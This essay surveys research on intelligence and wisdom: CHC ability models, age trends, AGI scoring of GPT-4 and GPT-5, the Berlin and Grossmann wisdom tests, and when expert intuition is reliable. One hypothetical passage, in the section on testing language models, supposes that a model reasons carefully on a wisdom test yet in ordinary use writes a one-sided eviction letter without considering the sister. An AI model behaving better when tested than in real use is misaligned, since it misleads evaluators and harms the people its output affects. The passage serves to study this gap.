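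Scherrer and colleagues tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart. Neither fluid ability nor need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking, significantly predicted gains in crystallised intelligence, and nor did the combination of the two. But fluid ability and need for cognition each predicted gains in the other.

This result is weak evidence against the theory. A thirteen-year-old has been accumulating knowledge for years, so one more year may change her score too little to measure well. Pupils who follow the same curriculum also learn many of the same facts, whatever their ability. The theory remains plausible as an account of how knowledge builds up over decades, but the evidence does not show how much of an adult's knowledge comes from fluid ability and how much from opportunity and interest.

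If the theory is right, people might learn less when a machine does their reasoning for them. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) explore this possibility mathematically in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. In one version of their model, AI use weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge so much that there is no longer a stable state in which people keep both abilities. They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is weak. They cite an experiment with 54 adults in which those who wrote essays with a language model were worse at recalling quotations immediately afterwards, but this does not show a lasting loss of knowledge.

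### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Intelligence turned out to involve more than fluid and crystallised abilities. The psychologist John Carroll surveyed decades of studies that used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. Researchers later combined his results with the work of Cattell and Horn into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which has three levels. Narrow abilities, such as scanning a page for a shape, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, including fluid and crystallised intelligence, are in the middle, and general intelligence is at the top. The number of abilities varies between versions of the model, but *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) lists nine broad abilities and about seventy narrow ones.

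In this model, processing speed and working memory are broad abilities related to fluid intelligence but separate from it. Jolakoski and colleagues cite evidence that success on puzzles like the dot puzzle depends partly on breaking a complex problem into simpler parts and attending to each separately. The newcomer did this when she singled out Ann.

Psychologists disagree about the top level. Horn doubted that a single general intelligence existed, whereas Carroll kept it in his model. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical fact that test scores correlate from the claim that one underlying capacity causes the correlation. The correlation is well established, but it has other possible explanations. Different tests may draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, or abilities may strengthen one another as a child develops. If either explanation is correct, "raw intelligence" is a useful summary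 of a person's scores, like an average mark at school, and need not be a single quantity of mental power that some people have more of than others.

### Mechanics and pragmatics

The German psychologist Paul Baltes, who studied development across the lifespan, divided intelligence slightly differently. His "mechanics" of intelligence are the basic operations of perceiving, comparing and remembering, which depend closely on the condition of the brain. His "pragmatics" are what culture and experience add, including language, professional skill, and knowledge about oneself and how to live. He compared them to the hardware and software of a computer.

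The mechanics in Baltes's scheme are close to fluid intelligence together with speed and memory. The pragmatics are broader than what most tests of crystallised intelligence measure, since a vocabulary test doesn't measure whether someone knows how to handle a brother. Baltes placed wisdom within the pragmatics, so his scheme includes a place for it, unlike a list of test scores.

Baltes used the pianist Arthur Rubinstein as an example of how knowledge can compensate for lost speed. Rubinstein explained that in old age, when his fingers were slower, he played fewer pieces, practised them more, and slowed down before fast passages so that the audience would hear them as faster. The comparison with a computer is imperfect because software leaves the hardware unchanged, whereas long mental training is sometimes accompanied by changes in the structure of the brain, although brain scans cannot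 show which cells changed or why.

### How abilities change with age

Timothy Salthouse, an American psychologist of ageing, argued in 1996 that slower processing explains much of the decline in older people's reasoning and memory. He described two ways this could happen. When time is short, a slow thinker spends it on the early steps of a problem and never reaches the later ones. Even without a deadline, the result of an early step may fade from memory before the thinker finishes the step that needs it. For example, someone with unlimited time to work through a proof may still lose track of which case they are considering.

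Hartshorne and Germine (2015) found that different mental abilities peak at different ages. They used results from 48,537 people who took tests online, along with the published norms of standard intelligence and memory tests. Speed of processing peaked at about 18 or 19 and declined immediately afterwards. Short-term memory improved until about 25 and began to fall at around 35. The ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes peaked in people's forties or fifties. Vocabulary peaked in the late sixties or early seventies in the online sample.

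Like the studies of wisdom and age, these comparisons mix the effects of growing older with those of being born earlier, such as having had less schooling. Vocabulary shows how much this can matter. It peaked in the late forties in the older test norms, but about twenty years later in life in the online sample. Human biology cannot have changed that fast, and Hartshorne and Germine suggested that the causes were better education and more jobs that involve reading. People who choose to take tests online may also be unusual.

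Following the same people for years avoids the comparison between generations but introduces other problems. People improve at tests they have taken before, and those in poor health tend to drop out. Salthouse argued in 2009 that practice hides real decline, and that some abilities begin to fall in healthy, educated adults in their twenties and thirties. Correcting for practice is difficult. Jolakoski and colleagues describe simulations in which practice had no effect, but an analysis that ignored differences between generations still showed one. Part of the difficulty is that a person's age is the year of the test minus the year of birth, so none of the three can change while the other two stay fixed.

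The broad pattern holds despite these doubts because it appears in both kinds of study. Fluid reasoning peaks and declines earlier than knowledge, and its decline steepens in old age. In one study that Jolakoski and colleagues cite, average fluid ability fell much faster between the ages of 70 and 85 than between 50 and 70. The exact ages are less certain, and averages are a poor guide to individuals because people of the same age differ widely.

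If some abilities fall with age while others rise, their combination might peak in between. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2025) took age trends for 16 dimensions from published research and put them on a common scale. The dimensions included fluid and crystallised intelligence, personality traits, emotional intelligence, financial literacy, moral reasoning and resistance to the sunk cost bias, the tendency to continue with something because one has already spent money or effort on it. Their combined index peaked between ages 55 and 60.

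That peak depends on which dimensions Gignac and Zajenkowski included and how they weighted them. They tried two sets of weights, and the peak stayed at the same age. But older adults scored well below young ones when intelligence and core personality traits dominated the index, and about the same when the other dimensions counted for more. Any errors in the underlying age trends would also affect the index. The results give some support to the idea that people in their late fifties are well equipped for difficult decisions, although Gignac and Zajenkowski did not observe people making such decisions.

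### Why a large vocabulary is not wisdom

The late peak of vocabulary does not by itself show that people grow wiser until they are nearly seventy, though it is easy to read it that way. In *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023) asked roughly 400 young adults what being intelligent means, and the answers leaned towards knowledge. Someone who already equates intelligence with knowing a lot may easily equate knowing a lot with being wise.

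In the example of the house, a lawyer might know the word "usufruct", which means the right to live in and use someone else's property. That knowledge is useful because it suggests that the sister could stay in the house while her brother keeps his share. But the lawyer could define the word perfectly and still advise an immediate lawsuit without asking what the mother had promised. A vocabulary test supplies the question, has an agreed answer, and doesn't measure what the test-taker would do with that knowledge.

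Crystallised intelligence is part of wisdom, but wisdom also requires good ends and an awareness of one's own ignorance. Psychologists have measured the correlation between scores for wisdom and ability, but even a high correlation would not show that the two are the same, since different properties such as height and weight can also be correlated.

Practical intelligence, or knowing how to get things done, may also be separate from fluid and crystallised intelligence. Coane and colleagues cite research in which it appears independent of both, and mention people who do the arithmetic needed to run a street business but fail mathematics at school. They also cite a study that found a fairly strong correlation between practical and general intelligence, so the separation is probably incomplete.

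### Scoring AI systems with the same model

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues use the CHC model to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. They chose ten abilities based on the model, gave each ten points, and adapted human tests to measure them. People grade the answers by hand, so two graders can reach different totals.

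Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
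| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, language and mathematics, and none for storing new memories. Neither model could carry what happened in one conversation into later ones, because ordinary use did not change the model after training. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, call this a kind of amnesia. A model can partly compensate by keeping a long document in view while it works, but they argue that this is impractical over weeks or months. In investment theory terms, GPT-5 could reason about a new problem but could not turn that reasoning into lasting knowledge.

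GPT-4 scored eight out of ten for knowledge and zero for on-the-spot reasoning, so a system can acquire broad knowledge without first being good at solving new problems. Cattell described the opposite order, in which fluid ability comes first and produces knowledge, but his theory was about people, so GPT-4's scores do not refute it.

Broad knowledge also did not guarantee awareness of its limits. GPT-5 scored nine out of ten for general knowledge but zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Khoja and Hiscott report that it hallucinated on more than 30 per cent of the questions in one test of obscure facts, and that Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often.

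One objection to the total score is that an average can hide a complete failure on one ability behind a strength in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter calculation. If a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, the ordinary average is 50. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is 30, and the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more, is 18. Fourati averages over the whole range of such measures. On his scale GPT-5 falls from 58 per cent, its score in an earlier version of the paper, to 24, and GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7.

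Fourati is right that strengths don't always make up for weaknesses, but his figures depend partly on a number he picked. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still be severely impaired by a zero for memory storage. They recommend reporting the whole profile, which avoids the problem better than any formula. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the tests and weights were chosen for AI and do not come from the CHC model, so the evidence behind the model does not support those choices.

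Krakauer objects to the word "general", which in psychology refers to the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities a system has. He analysed the scores of 19 language models on five tests and found that one dimension accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, far more than in people. But this is probably largely because developers build each model to improve on the last, so later models are better at nearly everything. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they need only psychology's list of abilities. That seems fair, although it means that their total is not a machine's equivalent of an IQ.

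A deeper worry is that a test may not measure the same ability in a machine as in a person. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* asks whether applying the CHC model to language models is a category error, since researchers validated it on people. Horn's hospital problem shows how the ability measured could differ. If a model has seen thousands of similar puzzles in training, an item meant to test fluid reasoning tests its memory instead. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to guard against this.

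Scores can also underestimate a model's ability to reason. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text, which suggests that they had more trouble seeing the shapes than working out the rule. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac concluded from the scores of 591 language models that the models showed something like crystallised intelligence but little sign of fluid intelligence. GPT-5's seven points for reasoning suggest that this conclusion no longer held a year later.

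The profile reflects the state of AI in 2025. In August 2026 the web page on which Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja, who helped to write the definition, estimated a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast. He and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought that storing new memories would require a breakthrough.

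## Measuring wisdom apart from intelligence

Paul Baltes, who counted wisdom among the pragmatics of intelligence, also led the Berlin group that built the first formal test of wisdom. The group published the test in 1990 and defined wisdom as expertise in the "fundamental pragmatics of life", roughly how human lives go and how to live one well. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023) observe in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* that there are now almost as many definitions of wisdom as teams studying it.

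There are two main types of wisdom test. In performance tests, people respond to a difficult problem and raters score their responses. In self-report scales, people describe themselves.

### The Berlin test

A participant in the Berlin test hears a short description of somebody's problem and thinks aloud about it. In one problem, a fifteen-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and the participant has to say what one could consider and do. Trained raters score the transcript on five criteria, usually from 1 to 7, but they don't score whether the advice is correct.

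Imagine that a man answers that fifteen is far too young and her parents should forbid it. Most people would agree with him, but he would score close to 1 on every criterion. A woman talks for ten minutes, and the raters find something for each criterion:

- Factual knowledge covers human nature, development and relationships. She says that first love feels permanent at fifteen, and that a girl in such a hurry may be trying to escape something at home.
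- Procedural knowledge covers ways of handling life's problems. She would talk to the girl alone first, ask what she expects marriage to change, and suggest a long engagement, because a flat refusal might make her run away.
- Lifespan contextualism means seeing how age, period and culture affect a problem. She remarks that the girl's great-grandmother may have married at sixteen, when leaving school early cost a girl less.
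- Value relativism means acknowledging and tolerating values other than one's own. She would want to know whether the family cares more about religious duty than about independence.
- The last criterion is recognising and managing uncertainty. She admits that she doesn't know whether the girl is pregnant or whether anyone is pressing her, and would delay anything irreversible until she found out.

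If her ratings were 5, 5, 4, 4 and 6, she would average 4.8, a very good score. In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) gave the test to people in the Austrian province of Carinthia, using a problem about people who realise they have not achieved what they once wanted. Ordinary participants averaged 2.6, while people nominated as particularly wise averaged 3.2.

Raters agree only moderately. In the Austrian study, two students scored each criterion, and the correlation between their ratings ranged from .47 for lifespan contextualism to .72 for procedural knowledge. The total across all ten ratings was more reliable, at .85, where 1 means perfect consistency.

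The criteria mostly reward how much a person considers. Somebody who says that no custom could justify marrying off a child might lose points on the value relativism criterion, even if he is right. None of the criteria measures what the participant wants, so a well-informed swindler could score well.

### Conflict stories and self-report scales

The psychologist Igor Grossmann developed a performance test that depends less on knowledge of life. Participants read about a conflict, for example in a letter to an advice column, and say how they think it will unfold and why. Raters look for six things: taking the perspectives of those involved, expecting change, considering several possible outcomes, seeking compromise, seeking a resolution, and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge.

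The quarrel over the dead mother's house would make a suitable story. A participant who predicts that the brother will win because the law is on his side has considered only one outcome from one viewpoint. Another participant might say that the sister probably sees the house as thanks from her mother, and that the brother may soften if he doesn't need the money this year. If this participant adds that the siblings could agree to sell in two years, but that it is hard to tell what will happen without knowing what the mother promised, the answer should score on nearly all six.

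Both tests are about other people's problems. Psychologists distinguish general wisdom, which is insight into life in general, from personal wisdom, which is insight into one's own life. A test of personal wisdom developed in Bremen asks participants to think aloud about what they are like as a friend, including how they act in difficult situations and what they would like to change.

Self-report scales take less work to score because nobody has to rate transcripts. The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale covers thinking deeply, reflecting on oneself and caring about others. Respondents score lower on it if they agree that it is better not to know too much about things they cannot change. The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale covers painful experiences, reminiscence, humour, openness and handling emotions. The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory measures inner peace and feeling part of a greater whole.

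Wise people know their limitations and may rate themselves modestly on self-report wisdom scales, while a fool may sincerely report that he always looks at all sides of a question. Dong and colleagues tested whether people with high wisdom scores also tend to present themselves too favourably. The correlation was .27 for the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale and practically zero for the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, on which people recall one particular conflict with a friend and report what they did during it. Asking about a specific occasion seems to reduce self-flattery, though people can still remember their behaviour too favourably.

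### The Common Wisdom Model

In 2019 a group of wisdom researchers formed a task force to agree on a definition of wisdom. Their Common Wisdom Model defines it as morally grounded reasoning and problem-solving in situations that can affect other people. The model has two parts. The first, perspectival metacognition, includes considering several viewpoints, balancing and integrating them, reflecting, fitting the solution to the context, and being humble about what one knows. The second, moral aspiration, means wanting to balance one's own interests with those of others, to pursue the truth, and to recognise a shared humanity with people outside one's group.

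The second part excludes the swindler, as Aristotle would have wanted. A swindler may be excellent at taking his victim's perspective, but he does not care about balancing her interests with his own.

The psychologist Judith Glück thinks the model describes wise reasoning well and wise behaviour less well. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life* (2020), she writes that after twenty years of research she could probably give an answer that raters would score as wise, yet in family conflicts and useless meetings she sometimes yells and slams doors, or would like to. At those moments she lacks emotional regulation, which the model doesn't list. In a 2010 survey, thirty experts rated the importance of characteristics of wisdom from 1 to 9, giving empathy 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0. Glück suspects that the task force left such characteristics out because it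 kept only what nearly all the researchers it surveyed agreed on.

Glück and Weststrate later proposed a model in which feelings and attitudes determine how much a person's knowledge and reasoning affect what she does. A family mediator may know a great deal about inheritance quarrels but fail to use it when her own brother wants to sell the house. If the model is right, no test that uses a stranger's problem can measure the whole of wisdom, even with careful scoring. The model is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it in real crises, where it matters most, because they don't put people into crises to study how wisely they behave.

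### How wisdom scores relate to intelligence

Dong and colleagues combined 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence from 17 samples. The average correlation was .15 when wisdom was measured with performance tests, so intelligence accounts for about 2 per cent (.15 squared) of the variation in scores on those tests. For self-report scales, the average was .03, too small to distinguish from zero.

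The averages conceal differences between tests. The table gives the correlations that Dong and colleagues found for each, along with those for age:

| Test | Type | Correlation with intelligence | Correlation with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin test | Performance | .22 | −.02 |
| Bremen test | Performance | .08 | .03 |
| Grossmann's conflict stories | Performance | .05 | .11 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | Self-report | .08 | .05 |
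| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | Self-report | .09 | .07 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | Self-report | −.01 | .10 |
| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | Self-report | −.10 | −.05 |

Only the Berlin test's correlation with intelligence is clearly above zero, which makes sense because people earn credit for knowledge and have to talk at length. Across all the wisdom tests, scores correlated .21 with crystallised intelligence and .07 with fluid intelligence. Openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity about unfamiliar ideas, predicted scores on the Berlin test about as well as intelligence did.

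Unreliable tests might hide a stronger relationship. Random error weakens a correlation according to this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

If both tests have a reliability of .85, an observed correlation of .15 implies a true one of about .18. Even if both reliabilities were as low as .5, the true correlation would be only .30. Selective publication doesn't seem to explain the result either, since about 41 per cent of the correlations came from unpublished work, and they averaged the same as the published ones.

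Darboh's meta-analysis of 22 studies, in *The Ontogenetic Course and Multicomponent Nature of Wise Reasoning*, also found that wise reasoning was positively related to both kinds of intelligence, and more robustly to crystallised intelligence. *Wisdom and fluid intelligence are dissociable in healthy older adults* (2022) reports on 141 people with an average age of 76. Their wisdom scores had no relationship with processing speed (.02) and a small one with executive functioning (.18), the ability to plan and control one's thinking. The small relationship was no longer significant after adjusting for age, sex and education. But the participants rated their own wisdom, so the results are better evidence of how wise quick thinkers say they are than of how wise they are.

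### The empty corner

Intelligence could be essential to wisdom even if the two correlate only weakly. Among professional basketball players, height may predict little about success, but hardly anyone five feet tall becomes a professional. The intelligence threshold that Glück and Weststrate suggest for wisdom would work the same way.

If intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for wisdom, a scatterplot with one dot for each person, intelligence on the horizontal axis and wisdom on the vertical, should form a rough triangle. The upper left corner should be empty, because nobody with low intelligence would be very wise. The lower right corner should contain plenty of intelligent people who are not wise. A straight line through the middle of the dots would describe this pattern badly.

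Necessary-condition analysis measures the empty corner of the scatterplot. The researcher draws a ceiling line along the upper edge of the dots, then calculates the effect size by dividing the area above the line by the total area where dots could fall. If both scores run from 0 to 10, and the ceiling rises in a straight line from a wisdom score of 4 at zero intelligence to 10 at an intelligence of 6, the empty triangle has an area of ½ × 6 × 6 = 18 out of 100, and the effect size is .18. A person with an intelligence of 3 could reach a wisdom score of at most 7. Above an intelligence of 6, the ceiling no longer limits wisdom scores.

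In *Intelligence and wisdom* (2022), Glück and Scherpf applied this method to two samples. In the first, 318 people in three age groups (15 to 20, 30 to 40, and 60 to 70) took the Berlin test and tests of both kinds of intelligence. Crystallised intelligence was necessary for a high wisdom score in all three groups. Fluid intelligence was necessary only among adolescents and younger adults, and only below a certain threshold. In the second sample, 155 people aged 23 to 90 took four wisdom tests. Crystallised intelligence was again necessary but not sufficient for high scores on the performance tests. Scores on the self-report scales did not form a triangle. They had no relationship with fluid intelligence and rose steadily with crystallised intelligence.

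These results fit the threshold idea, but an empty corner can have other causes. If a sample includes few people with very low intelligence, none of them may be wise just by chance. An ordinary positive correlation between two scores also leaves the upper left corner fairly empty. And the Berlin test requires people to put their thoughts into words. A kind and perceptive man with a small vocabulary might handle the fifteen-year-old very well but score poorly when describing how he would do it. Crystallised intelligence would then be necessary for the test but perhaps less so for wisdom. The triangle appeared on performance tests but not on self-report scales, as one would expect if this were part of the explanation, though the faults of self-report scales could also account for the difference.

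### Whether older people score higher

Dong and colleagues combined 139 correlations between wisdom and age and found a negligible average of .04. In samples of old people the correlation was −.11, so the oldest tended to score slightly lower, though the result only just reached statistical significance. Individual studies disagree widely about age, so an average near zero is unsurprising.

The best-known evidence for gains with age comes from a 2010 study of American adults by Grossmann and colleagues. Participants read stories about conflicts between groups and between individuals, and predicted what would happen. Those over sixty were more likely than young and middle-aged people to consider multiple perspectives, look for compromise and recognize the limits of their own knowledge, even though their fluid intelligence was lower. The gain seems to depend partly on the test, however. When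 Dong and colleagues pooled all the studies using Grossmann's stories, the correlation with age was .11, the highest for any of the tests but still small.

Glück and colleagues studied an Austrian sample of 47 people nominated as wise and 123 others. They reasoned that average scores need not rise with age, since most people may never become wise, but that the very wisest should be older than everybody else. The top quarter of scorers was not older than the rest on any of the four tests, and was younger on the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale. The part of that scale about thinking deeply had a correlation of −.39 with age. One possible reason is that all the items in this part describe an unwise attitude, so participants have to disagree to score well. Keeping track of such reversals is hard work, which may have lowered older people's scores.

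Years later, Glück still expected wisdom to stay unchanged with age in most people and to peak in early old age in a small group, but she wrote that she had yet to see a test that showed this pattern. Either her expectation or the tests could be wrong.

Darboh's meta-analysis of 52 studies found that wisdom rises with age, and that general wisdom rises more than personal wisdom. In her own study of 181 younger and 163 older adults, the older adults scored higher on personal wisdom, which was self-reported, but the two groups scored the same on general wisdom, which she measured by performance. Memory predicted general wisdom better than personal wisdom, especially among the older adults, so people whose memory is failing may find it harder to show what they have learned. Almost all of these studies also do not separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations.

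### Whether the tests measure wisdom

The low correlation with intelligence shows that wisdom is something separate only if the tests do measure wisdom. The main reason to doubt that they do is that correlations between them usually range from .20 to .40, which is low for tests of a single quality. In the Austrian study, the Berlin test correlated only slightly more with three self-report wisdom scales (.23 to .30) than with inductive reasoning (.10) and vocabulary (.13).

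Glück and Weststrate reply with the Indian story of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and describe a different animal. On this view, the tests disagree because each measures a different part of one complicated thing, so a test of knowledge about life need not agree closely with a test of compassion. The low correlations fit this view, but they fit equally well with the possibility that researchers have given one name to several unrelated good qualities. When Glück and colleagues looked for groups among the subscales, they found three, which largely matched three of the tests, and the correlations between the groups were only .11 to .17. They concluded that there was little evidence for a strong common factor.

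A better reply is that people whom others consider wise score higher on wisdom tests. In the Austrian study, people nominated as wise outscored control participants on all four tests, by about half a standard deviation on the Berlin test. When the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary, the difference on the Berlin test fell just short of statistical significance, but the differences on the self-report scales hardly changed. Nomination is also an imperfect measure of wisdom, because some people barely knew the person they nominated.

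Jason Swartwood's *Can We Measure Practical Wisdom?* (2020) makes a more basic objection. It argues that existing tests may pick out some prerequisites of practical wisdom but do not measure practical wisdom itself, which is a normative ideal. A practically wise person grasps what she ought to do. Two people might consider the same facts, perspectives and uncertainties in the case of the fifteen-year-old, yet one might recommend the wedding and the other advise against it. They could receive the same score, though at most one of them may have judged correctly. To tell them apart, the raters would have to know what should happen, which would require the wisdom they were trying to measure.

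Psychologists have partial answers. Glück acknowledges the problem and proposes checking a model of wisdom against ordinary people's views, experts' views, predictions about matters such as age, and thought experiments borrowed from philosophy. She admits that the predictions are somewhat circular, because they come from existing ideas about wisdom. Glück and Weststrate say that behaviour can be wise even if it turns out badly, since some situations cannot end well. This is a good reason to score how people deliberate, but it doesn't help with someone who deliberates carefully towards the wrong goal, and Swartwood's objection seems correct in that case. So although the tests are named for wisdom, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the habits of thought psychologists associate with wisdom vary largely independently of intelligence, at least among people with enough education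 to express them.

### Problems that analysis cannot settle

Johnson and colleagues offer an explanation of why the two might vary independently. They call the problems that need wisdom intractable, and the quarrel over the house has three of the seven features on their list: values with no common scale, outcomes that nobody can list, and a decision that will change what people want. Chess has another, a best answer that is too laborious to compute. The rest of the list is:

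- Tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later, as with the weather.
- The rules of the situation change over time, so past patterns stop holding.
- The situation is new and lies outside anything the person has met.

People cope with such problems partly through simple strategies, including rules of thumb and stories about cause and effect. One rule might be to keep promises to the dead, and one story might be that the sister is angry because she feels unthanked. These strategies need information, can conflict, and sometimes give absurd results. People use metacognition to manage them, which involves seeking out the sister's side before applying the rule, choosing between the rule and the story when they disagree, and noticing when the answer would make everyone miserable.

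Intelligence tests, by contrast, consist almost entirely of problems that analysis can solve, such as the grid of dots. If choosing and checking strategies is a separate ability from carrying them out, scores on the two kinds of test need not agree. The account also links humility, perspective-taking and attention to context, which seem unrelated in the Berlin criteria, as ways of managing strategies that may fail.

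The weakness of the seven-feature list is that some of the features depend on who is trying to solve the problem. A faster mind can compute more, so fewer problems are too large for it. A person with wide experience finds fewer situations new. But thinking faster doesn't put money and years of care on a common scale. More capacity would therefore remove only some of the need for wisdom, and the list doesn't show how much of the difficulty of an ordinary dilemma would remain.

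### Testing language models

Language models give long, balanced answers to personal problems, so they seem likely to do well on the Berlin test. In a similar study, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked people to rate advice on moral dilemmas from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. On average, people rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

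Those ratings record readers' impressions, but this is less of a defect than it sounds because some researchers also use untrained raters for the Berlin test. Dong and colleagues report moderate to large correlations between untrained and trained raters' scores. The ratings are good evidence that a language model can write advice that people find wise.

It is weaker evidence about how the model arrived at the advice. Human participants in the Berlin test don't know the criteria, so someone who mentions the girl's culture and the limits of their own knowledge has presumably thought of them independently. But the criteria and examples of good answers have been in print for decades and were probably in a language model's training data. The model could cover all five criteria because good answers usually do. Changing the problem would help separate the two explanations. If the tester adds that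 the fiancé is forty, advice that responds to the girl's situation should change sharply, while advice that follows a formula might only gain another sentence about differing values.

Self-report scales are even less useful for measuring wisdom in language models. One item on the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale is "I have overcome many painful events in my life", and a model's agreement with it would not be evidence of wisdom.

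Performance tests also measure people at their best. The problem is fully described, the participant has no stake in it, and the setting encourages careful thought. Glück can do well under those conditions and still slam doors at home. A language model can show a similar gap between tests and ordinary use. A brother who wants to sell the house may describe his sister as a squatter and ask for help with a letter to evict her. A model that would discuss both sides thoughtfully in a test might simply write the letter. To find out, researchers would have to give it the one-sided request without announcing a dilemma, and see whether it asks about the sister.

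The source of a good answer may matter little to someone who only wants advice, because the answer is what he receives. It matters more if he relies on the model for months, because one good answer is weak evidence that the next hundred will be good.

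## When experience teaches and when it does not

Wisdom scores hardly rise with age, so living longer is not enough to make people wise. Similarly, some professionals develop remarkable judgement over a career, while others with as much experience do little better than beginners. Psychologists can explain much of that difference, and part of the explanation also applies to wisdom.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

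The explanation draws heavily on the work of two psychologists who expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied firefighting commanders and admired their judgement. The commanders rarely compared options. They usually thought of one plausible plan, imagined carrying it out, and then used it, adjusted it or moved on to another. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt no less sure about the next candidate.

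When they compared notes, Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern she has learned, and the pattern supplies the answer. People can acquire such patterns only under two conditions:

1. The environment contains regular cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next.
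2. People have a chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

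Share prices fail the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price, so a trader can watch the market for thirty years without finding a dependable sign. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting is equally hopeless. They cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. But useful cues might exist, and the experts might have had no chance to learn them because feedback can take ten years to arrive.

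People can learn from regular cues even when outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds are stable, so she can learn which bets are favourable. However, regular cues and the opportunity to learn them do not guarantee skill. Baseball scouts had plenty of opportunity to learn which young players would succeed, yet they gave too much weight to how a player looked.

The same person can have good judgement in one part of a job and poor judgement in another. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which experienced people perform well, including livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and others in which they perform poorly, including stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at noticing fraud. Kahneman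 and Klein warn that people can't tell where their judgement is good from how confident they feel, because confidence depends largely on whether the information fits together, even when it is poor.

### A forecaster and an adviser

In the early twentieth century, a New York doctor was famous for recognising typhoid in its early stages by feeling patients' tongues. He was nearly always right because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself, so each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

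The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce what he called wicked learning environments, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more precise by separating the setting in which people learn something from the setting in which they use it. An environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically, for example because the learner never sees some outcomes.

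According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game*, one of Hogarth's examples of somebody well placed to develop good intuitions was a meteorologist. If a forecaster announces a 70 per cent chance of rain on 100 days of the year and it rains on 55 of them, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. By the end of the year she knows that she should have said something closer to 55 per cent, and she can test the correction the following year. She learns the result whether she predicted rain or sunshine, and her forecasts don't affect the weather. Even so, forecasters predict routine temperature and rainfall better than hail, perhaps partly because hail gives them fewer chances to learn.

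Suppose an adviser helps people decide whether to change careers or leave a marriage. He sees 40 clients a year. Ten of them write to him later, and eight of those are happy with how things turned out, so he concludes that his advice works four times out of five. But the share of all his clients who are happy could be anywhere from 20 per cent (8 of 40), if the 30 who never wrote are all unhappy, to 95 per cent (38 of 40), if they are all happy. He can learn almost nothing from his experience about where in that range the true figure lies.

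Even if an adviser heard back from everyone he advised, he would not learn how their alternatives would have turned out. Suppose he advised a lawyer to stay at her firm when she wanted to become a teacher, and five years later she tells him she is content. She might have been happier teaching, but neither of them can find out. Employers have a similar problem, because they never see how the candidates they rejected would have performed.

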